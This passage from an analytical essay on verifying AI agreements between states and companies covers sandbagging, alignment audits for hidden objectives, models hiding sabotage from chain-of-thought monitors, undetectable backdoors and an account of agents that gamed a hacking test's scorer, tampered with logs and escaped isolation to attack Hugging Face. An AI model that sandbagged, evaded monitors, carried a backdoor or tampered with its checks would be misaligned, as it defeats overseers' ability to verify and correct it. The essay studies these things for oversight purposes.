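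An enclave could in principle run agreed retraining without releasing the weights, which would keep them secret while allowing the kind of access that worked best against sandbagging. It could also report only whether a score exceeded the limit, which would matter if knowing a rival's exact position made a race more dangerous. The two sides would still have to settle which tasks to use. The inspected developer would want to know that the questions were fair, but if it saw them in advance, it could prepare its system to fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that even a verified score below a limit needs separate analysis to show that the limit addresses the danger.

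Access is mainly a legal and political problem. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work of the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

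Even an inspection that met all five requirements would cover only the systems a rival declared. A government could submit its commercial models and keep a stronger one for itself, so inspectors would also need to account for the country's computing power.

### Evidence from outside the test

After its measurement failed, METR turned to indirect evidence. From the scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. A rival would know the trend but might not get the private scores.

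Published results are the easiest evidence to collect. Companies that compete for customers want to show what their systems can do. OpenAI, for example, announced Astra with a quotation from ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt saying that it had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. Such results give a useful lower bound on a system's capability if readers know the test conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that press reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. A secret state project has no customers to impress and may publish nothing.

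Testing a released product protects against sandbagging better than an inspection does. A rival's analysts can buy access under another name and give the system ordinary-looking work, so the developer can't tell which requests are tests and the system has fewer clues that it is being tested. Customers will also try many harnesses that inspectors would not think of. But public versions may refuse dangerous requests, and the developer's strongest system may be unreleased.

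Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff can provide information about those unreleased systems. Employees may know the best internal score and the settings that produced it, which no outside test would reveal. But a source can exaggerate or misunderstand a result.

An agreement meant to prevent an intelligence explosion most needs to verify how much AI contributes to a developer's own research. The public evidence is thin and comes largely from developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but a rival can't check the records behind that judgement. Outsiders could look for more progress than a developer's staff and chips seem to explain, although one good algorithmic idea would produce the same pattern. Internal records of which experiments AI systems designed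 and ran would be more direct evidence, but developers guard them closely because they also reveal research methods.

Indirect evidence can also help inspectors decide which test results to doubt. OpenAI, for example, questioned Sol's low score because of what Sol had achieved elsewhere. If a system failed a test of research skill while its developer's research was speeding up, inspectors would have grounds to demand another test with more access.

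## Verifying a rival's goals, and its system's goals

A rival could know everything a system can do and still not know whether anyone will use it to do harm. The rival would also need to know what the government or company that owns the system intends, and what the system itself would pursue if nobody were directing it. The owner's intentions and the system's goals can each be harmful or harmless, independently of the other, so there are four possible cases.

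| | The system does what its owner wants | The system pursues other goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner wants restraint** | The rival is safe while the owner's policy lasts | Both sides face a system that nobody controls |
| **The owner wants to dominate** | The rival is in danger because the system works as designed | Both sides are in danger, and the owner may not know it |

Suppose a state thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival wants restraint and a 90 percent chance that the rival's system does what its owner wants. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 72 percent. If a perfect audit cleared the system, that chance would rise only to 80 percent.

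### What restraint can reveal about a government

A government that planned to exploit an agreement would make the same promises as one that planned to keep it. Its actions can also be hard to interpret. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observes that many of the things states do to protect themselves make other states less safe, which is the dilemma of the title. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. AI is similarly ambiguous, because a system that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in a rival's.

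A state can still reveal its intentions by accepting a loss that an exploitative state would refuse. Kydd (2000) models these costly signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. Suppose state A doesn't know whether state B is cooperative or exploitative. Before the two choose whether to pause AI development, B can visibly restrain itself, for example by closing a large data centre for a year, at a loss of k. B's other payoffs depend on its type.

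| B's type | Both pause | B advances alone | Both race | B pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploitative | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If A sees no restraint, it races, and B gets 2. If A takes the restraint as proof of good intentions and pauses, a cooperative B also pauses and gets 6, a gain of 4, while an exploitative B advances and gets 4, a gain of 2. The restraint therefore separates the two types if it lowers B's payoff by between 2 and 4. Both types accept it if the reduction is less than 2, so A learns nothing, and neither type accepts it if the reduction is more than 4.

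B usually has to go first without knowing whether A will respond. Let a be the probability that A pauses after seeing the restraint. An exploitative B refuses the restraint if

k > a(T − R),

and a cooperative B accepts it if

k < aC + (1 − a)S − R.

The letters are those of the pausing game, with each type's own payoffs.

| Chance that A responds with a pause | Cost needed to deter an exploitative B | Most a cooperative B will pay | Can restraint separate them? |
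|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |

The two bounds meet when the chance is one third. Below that, a response is too unlikely for a cooperative B to give up enough to prove itself.

A cooperative B may prefer mutual restraint and still be unable to show this by signalling. If a cooperative B valued a joint pause at 4, as in the trust dilemma at the start, both types of B would gain 2 from winning A's trust. Both would be willing to make the same sacrifices to win it, so A could not tell them apart. Kydd shows that, in general, reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He uses this result to discuss how Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in the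 laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. Laboratory players, however, risk much less than a government that lets a rival overtake it in AI.

That risk can close the gap between the bounds. With a 50 percent chance of a response, if the cooperative state's payoff from pausing alone falls from 1 to −1, the largest loss it will accept to send the signal falls from 1.5 to 0.5, below the 1.0 needed to deter an exploitative state. The signal may itself lower that payoff, since *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, points out that actions that show a state's peaceful motives often leave it more vulnerable. Jervis expects states that can survive being cheated to find cooperation easier, because they can wait and see what the other side does. Nuclear forces might give both countries some of this protection,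 unless they expected AI to defeat those forces.

A restraint is a better signal if an exploitative state would lose more from it than a cooperative one. If an exploitative B would lose twice as much by closing the data centre, then with a 50 percent chance of a response, any loss to a cooperative B between 0.5 and 1.5 would distinguish the two types. According to Jervis, the clearest cases occur when weapons for attack differ from weapons for defence. A state that wants only security can then give up weapons for attack, and a state that starts building them gives early warning of its plans. Plan A's proposal to build each country's new data centres within the other's reach would have a similar effect, because a government planning a breakout would lose far more by accepting it.

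Jervis also shows how defensive measures can mislead. In 1936, according to Churchill, the German foreign minister expected new fortifications in the west to change the policies of Central European countries, because France would no longer be able to come to their aid. Likewise, a developer might harden its data centres to protect them from sabotage, or to prepare to race without fear of it. Training a more capable model also gives little indication of a developer's goals.

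A convincing signal also loses value over time. Jervis notes that leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors. A pause on AI might last through several changes of leadership, so each side would need fresh evidence of the other's intentions.

### Searching a system for a planted objective

An AI system's goals raise a different problem, because its developer may not know them either. In an alignment audit, investigators try to find out what objectives a system has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether this is possible. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams examined the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri,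 Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The result shows that people can find an objective a model has learned to hide, but one model gives little evidence of how often they would succeed. A team also can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for such agents to investigate, all from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, and trained the models not to confess it in two ways.

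The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could hold ordinary conversations with each target and, in most trials, use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each trial, which counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access the tool requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
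| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Chat | 30.9% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model complete raw text | Control of the full input | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | Control of the full input | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | Control of the full input | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

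The most successful tools took the model out of its usual role as an assistant, where it had learned to conceal the behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession. The same method might expose a system that served one government's officials differently from everyone else.

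On the easiest group of models, the five tools that used the weights raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on models that had been trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about four percentage points. The tools sometimes produced good evidence that the agent failed to interpret. In one case, they picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't realize that the model was writing code that only appeared to pass its tests.

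Inspectors might learn more from the weights if they also had an earlier version of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, whose agent compared a model's internal activity before and after additional training. It inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. A rival would therefore have reason to ask for intermediate versions as well as the finished model, but sharing them would reveal more of the developer's secrets.

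The audits' success depended heavily on how the developer had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2 percent for models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. A dishonest developer would choose the second method. If a rival thought there was a 30 percent chance of a hidden objective, and an audit with a 22 percent chance of detecting one found nothing, the rival should lower its estimate only to about 25 percent.

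An AI inspector would have a harder task than the agent in one respect. The agent knew that each model contained a planted behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An inspector would have to decide whether there is anything to find, and nine false accusations could end an agreement. False confessions could also mislead an inspector, since models adjusted to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have.

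The figures do not apply directly to frontier systems. A stronger investigator with more time might do much better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than goals that emerge gradually over a long training run, as an unintended objective in a frontier model might.

### When written reasoning stops being good evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage, and inspectors could do the same. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, the chain of thought has become weaker evidence. Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform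 on tests undetected and sometimes hide sabotage from the company's internal monitors.

OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These results are reassuring when a developer wants its model to behave, but less so for a rival, who has to consider that the developer may want its model to evade inspection. Fewer flags are also harder to interpret when the model has become better at avoiding them. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

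Future designs could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. An international agreement could include such a standard, and an inspector could check a model's architecture more easily than its objectives.

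### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools will not solve every version of the problem. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could deliver an accurate model that also approves any applicant who makes a tiny, secretly chosen change to the application.

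One of their constructions works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. If the trigger were a random 128-bit string, an inspector who tried a billion strings a second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of finding it. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, although retraining was the most effective method against sandbagging.

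This guarantee applies only to inspectors who can query the model but not read its weights, which might reveal the extra check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from inspectors who have the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method exactly but replaces the random numbers that start the process with specially chosen ones that look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple training methods and call it a proof of concept. They do not show that it works for large language models.

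Because testing the finished model can fail, they suggest verifying how the developer trained it. For the second construction, the verifier could supply the random numbers used in training, or several parties could generate them together. The joint method suits rivals because the numbers are random as long as one party is honest. But the inspectors would have to be involved before training began, and proving that the developer followed the procedure would take considerably more computing than the training. Verification would also require an agreed training method, but leading developers compete largely through secret improvements to their own methods. Even then, the proof would not show what goals an honestly trained model had learned.

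### What an audit would have to satisfy a rival

Developers audit their own systems to find behaviour they did not intend. To audit those systems, a rival would need more access than it is likely to get. The most effective tools in *AuditBench* required control of the model's full input, and others required the weights. Even if a secure enclave protected the weights, the tools' results could reveal more about a developer's methods than a test score would, because they describe the model's internal activity and training.

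Each side would also have to trust the auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made their models harder to audit by running an automated interrogation, collecting the answers that revealed the hidden behaviour, and training the models not to repeat them. A developer that knew which tools the inspectors would use could do the same. Inspectors would therefore want to keep some tools secret, but the developer would want to examine every tool before giving it access to the weights. The two sides might agree to pick tools at random from a large approved set, as inspectors do with visit dates, but a developer could still train against the whole set.

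Agreeing on what "safe" means may be harder. American auditors would consider a system's preference for Russia's interests a fault, but a Russian developer might consider it correct. A system that reliably follows its owner's orders passes the owner's audit, but it would also follow an order to attack a rival's networks. Advances in alignment reduce the danger to both states from an uncontrolled system, but they can increase the danger that one state poses to the other.

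A narrower standard might suit both countries. They could require each system to refuse certain orders even from its owner, such as orders to attack the other country's computers or to design a stronger successor without joint approval. Inspectors could then test whether the system refused them, instead of trying to describe all of its goals. The test would be worth little if the owner could retrain the system the next day to remove the refusals, so each side would still have to monitor the other's chips and stored models.

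### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have worked out what rivals could gain if these problems were solved. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who submit computer programs to act for them, each of which can read the other's code before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, a joint pause is worth 3 to each side, a race 2, advancing alone 4 and pausing alone 1. Both sides could submit the same program, which pauses if the other program is identical to it and advances otherwise.

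The programs match, so both sides pause and get 3. If one side submits a different program, the other's program advances, and the side that switched can get at most 2. Neither gains by changing its program, so a joint pause is now an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no outsider enforces an agreement. A side that changes its program reveals its plan before it can act on it, so no inspector has to catch cheating in time, as one must in the usual version of the game.

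Tennenholtz proves more generally that an equilibrium can produce any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the example, each side can always secure 2 by advancing, so many outcomes qualify, including a race. Readable programs therefore make cooperation possible but do not ensure it, because two governments that submitted programs that always advance would also be in equilibrium.

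The original program is also fragile, since a single extra space would make two equivalent programs count as different. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead use programs that try to prove what the other will do, so they can cooperate without having identical code. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, has each program simulate the other and copy its choice, but sometimes pause without simulating, so that the simulations don't continue forever. If each program does this 5 percent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. A rival that always advanced against such a program would get 0.05(4) + 0.95(2), or 2.1, less than the 3 it would get by always pausing.

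### Disclosing secrets only to a committed rival

Programs could also help with private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers two countries close to war over territory. Country 1 makes an offer, and Country 2 accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2 is strong or weak, and Country 2 has a vulnerability in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess Country 2's strength would also discover the vulnerability.

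Suppose the territory is worth 1, a war costs each side 0.1, and Country 2 has a 70 percent chance of winning if it is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak. Country 2 will then accept any share of at least 0.6 if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Country 2 is strong. If Country 1 offers 0.6, it guarantees peace and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak but fights a war worth 0.2 to it when Country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.62. Country 1 therefore makes the lower offer because it has the higher average payoff, even though it leads to war if Country 2 is strong.

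A strong Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, and Country 1 would then offer 0.6. But Country 1 would also learn where to strike. Suppose Country 1 gains 0.1 and Country 2 loses 0.3 if a surprise attack hits the weak point, while Country 1 loses 0.2 if it attacks the wrong place. Country 1 would attack after an inspection, but not on a guess. A strong Country 2 would therefore get 0.3 if it allowed inspections and 0.6 if it went to war, so it refuses inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

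Now suppose each country can make binding commitments that depend on the other's. Country 2 discloses everything only if Country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to offer 0.7 if Country 2 proves strong and 0.2 if it proves weak. Otherwise, Country 2 keeps its secrets and fights.

| | Without conditional disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 30% | 0% |
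| Country 1's average payoff | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Country 2's payoff if strong | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Country 2's payoff if weak | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Country 1 has no reason to refuse these terms, since fighting Country 2 would bring it only 0.48 on average. A weak Country 2 can't demand the larger share, because it can disclose only its true strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that commitments of this kind can support any efficient outcome in which each player does at least as well as it would under punishment.

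The result depends on strong assumptions. Both countries must know the possible payoffs and agree on the initial probabilities. Each must be able to read the other's commitment, verify what the other discloses and be sure that neither can change its commitment afterwards. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have these abilities. For example, a government could let a program decide whether to grant an inspection, but its rival would have to believe that officials could not override the program.

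It is also hard to prove that the code a player shares is the code that controls its behaviour, and reading that code may reveal secrets the player is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed results, and the box would delete its contents if one tried to send out anything else. Both sides would have to trust the box, much as they would an enclave. The copies would also have to understand each other, and a neural network's commitments may be encoded in billions of numbers instead of readable rules. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could interpret each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance, so rivals might need to cooperate on designing their systems before those systems could help them trust each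 other.

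## AI companies monitoring one another

Unlike rival states, two AI companies in the same country are subject to the same government, which changes several parts of the models. Sabotaging a competitor's data centre is a crime, so a company can't use the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If it catches a rival breaking an agreement, it can resume its own development, publish the evidence, complain to a regulator or sue.

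The option to sue makes cheating easier to deter. Take the pausing game with T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2, and suppose that two companies sign a contract under which a company caught cheating pays a fine of b. A caught cheat then gets R − b, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating falls to

(T − C) / (T − R + b).

A fine of 2 lowers it from one half to one quarter.

But the same legal system may forbid the contract. American competition law bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a joint promise to limit output. A court might see a joint promise to delay better products as similar, whatever its purpose, and courts don't generally enforce unlawful contracts. Each company may slow down on its own, but telling a rival "we pause if you pause" sounds like an offer to agree. A law that limited every developer, or that expressly allowed the agreement, would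 solve this problem.

Staff who move between companies also know how their former employers behave. Their opinions give a company a reason for restraint that governments mostly lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who chose the company because of a safety practice to tell the employers they turned down why. Those employers then take more interest in the practice, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Recruits also bring technical knowledge, so a company that pauses may lose its lead faster than a state would.

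### From a promise to pause to a promise with conditions

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would test models for dangerous capabilities and hold back those that were too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Other companies followed with similar policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these "if-then commitments" to a first version of a product, which a company should release early and keep revising. This may be a good way to learn about risk, but a commitment that may change is less useful to a rival that wants to base its own restraint on it.

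Anthropic has changed its safety policy. In the 2023 version, the company promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale, including the warning signs to test for, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released its first third-level model without the promised warning-sign tests for the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded the original wording.

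In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger revision that dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The critic Nathan Calvin includes this change in a list of Anthropic's retreats from safety, which Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list also includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

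A pledge to pause that depends on a company's lead works very differently from one that depends on a rival's conduct. Suppose companies A and B each promise to pause only while they are at least six months ahead. If A is nine months ahead and pauses, B closes the gap by a month each month, and A resumes after three months. If A is only four months ahead, neither pauses. The two can never pause together, because they can't both be ahead. The rule also ends restraint when the companies are close together, which is when they take the fewest precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic could answer that pausing alone in a close race only gives the lead to a less careful company, but that is an argument for making the pledge conditional on what the rival does.

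### When "we pause if you pause" holds

Two companies that both make this promise can keep it by pausing together or by racing together, so the promise alone doesn't determine which they will do. To pause together, they need a common starting date and a way for each to learn what the other did afterwards.

Suppose that both pause on an agreed date, with the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 now received every month. An evaluator reports on each company to the other. Each continues to pause until a report shows that the other has advanced, and then both race for good. A company that cheats gets T each month until the report arrives L months later, and R from then on. If it values each month at a fraction δ of the one before, keeping the pause is worthwhile when

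δ^L ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With δ at 0.95, the report can arrive up to 13 months late and still deter cheating. Without any report, L grows without bound and the left side falls to zero, so each company would cheat.

A company whose funding depends on new capabilities may gain much more from a secret advance. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability could help justify the fundraising. If this larger gain makes T 8 instead of 4, the report of cheating can be no more than three months late. Even that limit assumes that the cheating company can't win the race outright before the report arrives.

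Here too, a 2 percent monthly chance of a false alarm would add up to about a 22 percent chance of the pause collapsing within a year. Responding with a temporary return to racing would make the pause less fragile but would also be a weaker penalty.

If a developer will pause only when every other company does, each additional company makes that condition harder to meet. With four other companies, each given an independent 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is about 66 percent.

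### What the companies promised in September

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes a plan that Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026. First, Anthropic would act on its own to give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government involvement where necessary. Third, coordination would extend to authoritarian states.

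OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", Prothom Alo reported. OpenAI thus matched Anthropic's promise to be observed, which does not limit how fast either company advances. Neither made the harder promise to slow down if the other did. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he also promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. Zvi, who quotes the phrase, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would know it had reached that point.

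On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so b in the contract example is only the damage to a company's reputation.

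Legislation could supply the penalty. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies. A conditional pause depends on those thresholds and institutions.

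Gan has written companion papers on how far a single laboratory can commit itself and on racing among laboratories in one country. His paper on international agreements uses an AI Futures Project scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan took both figures from the scenario and fitted his model to them, so they are not evidence that assessors would have this effect.

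### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October. It gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Zvi considers this less than the employee-like access that Amodei had promised.

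According to METR's list of its work, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. The exercise was useful, but narrower than having a permanent place inside the company.

An embedded evaluator could check whether a developer was complying with a limit while a model was in training. Amodei's proposal includes checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that no current US regulation requires this. He added that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but their rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development.

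The evaluator then has to tell a rival whether the company complied without revealing how the company builds its models. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how this might work. METR sees confidential evidence and publishes its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR can publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Readers therefore learn METR's conclusions and whether they are missing something important.

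An assessment published on 5 November tested these rules on a company's speed, the subject that matters most for a pause. METR staff spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it.

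METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic required METR to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A competitor could learn the main conclusion but not check it.

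The conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But the company had broken no agreement, because no one had defined the pace it was supposed to keep. If two companies had agreed on a maximum pace and a way to measure it, METR could have reported only whether each had stayed below it. The companies might find it difficult to agree on a measure, since METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence.

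Thresholds can be just as hard to apply. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a rival had promised to pause once both companies crossed that threshold, the two would now be arguing about whether that condition had been met. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, since they will find reasons to excuse themselves when a release is near.

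### Who pays, appoints and dismisses the evaluator

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, whereas companies normally pay their financial auditors. It is funded by donations and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it accepts access to models and free use of them, and it can't assess a company that refuses access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that this dependence affected its pilot. METR offered companies a "silent exit" from the pilot, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim.

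Suppose an evaluator discovers a violation. It values its access at 10 and thinks it has a 40 percent chance of losing that access if it reports the violation, an expected loss of 4. If it stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that someone else exposes the violation, which would damage the evaluator's reputation by 30, an expected loss of 3. The evaluator therefore stays silent. If a second evaluator or protected whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure to 20 percent, silence would have an expected loss of 6 and the evaluator would report.

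Rivals will discount a report if they suspect such pressure. Suppose one company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is complying. A clean report from an evaluator that catches 80 percent of violations and never accuses a compliant company raises that chance to 83 percent. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the evaluator would clear the rival whatever it had done, the report raises it to only 69 percent.

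METR's record gives some grounds for confidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because the report's staff survey provided little evidence. Anthropic still gave METR wider access five months later. This is one case, though, and in others METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk.

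The larger weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Outside experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. The companies had also sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank cannot replace the examiners its regulator sends. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it. For a pause between companies, a public body could assign evaluators for fixed terms, or each company could choose one of the two evaluators who inspect its rival.

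Even when a company can't dismiss its evaluator, how the evaluator is paid matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled a market of private regulators in 2023 and warned against paying them only for the violations they catch. Companies would adapt their behaviour to how hard the regulators looked, which would discourage the regulators from improving their methods. They recommended paying each regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. The government then needs another way to discover what the regulator missed, such as a second inspection or an investigation after an accident.

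The number of evaluators limits what they can find. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier company because keeping up with its internal documents would take most of their time. Evaluators who work at several companies also become attractive targets for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

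### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators had less time and access after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

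The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, according to Greenblatt's summary. They also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked.

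The investigators established all this in six days, which shows that outsiders with access to internal records can reconstruct both conduct and apparent motive. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their account is therefore easier to check than METR's November assessment of Anthropic's speed.

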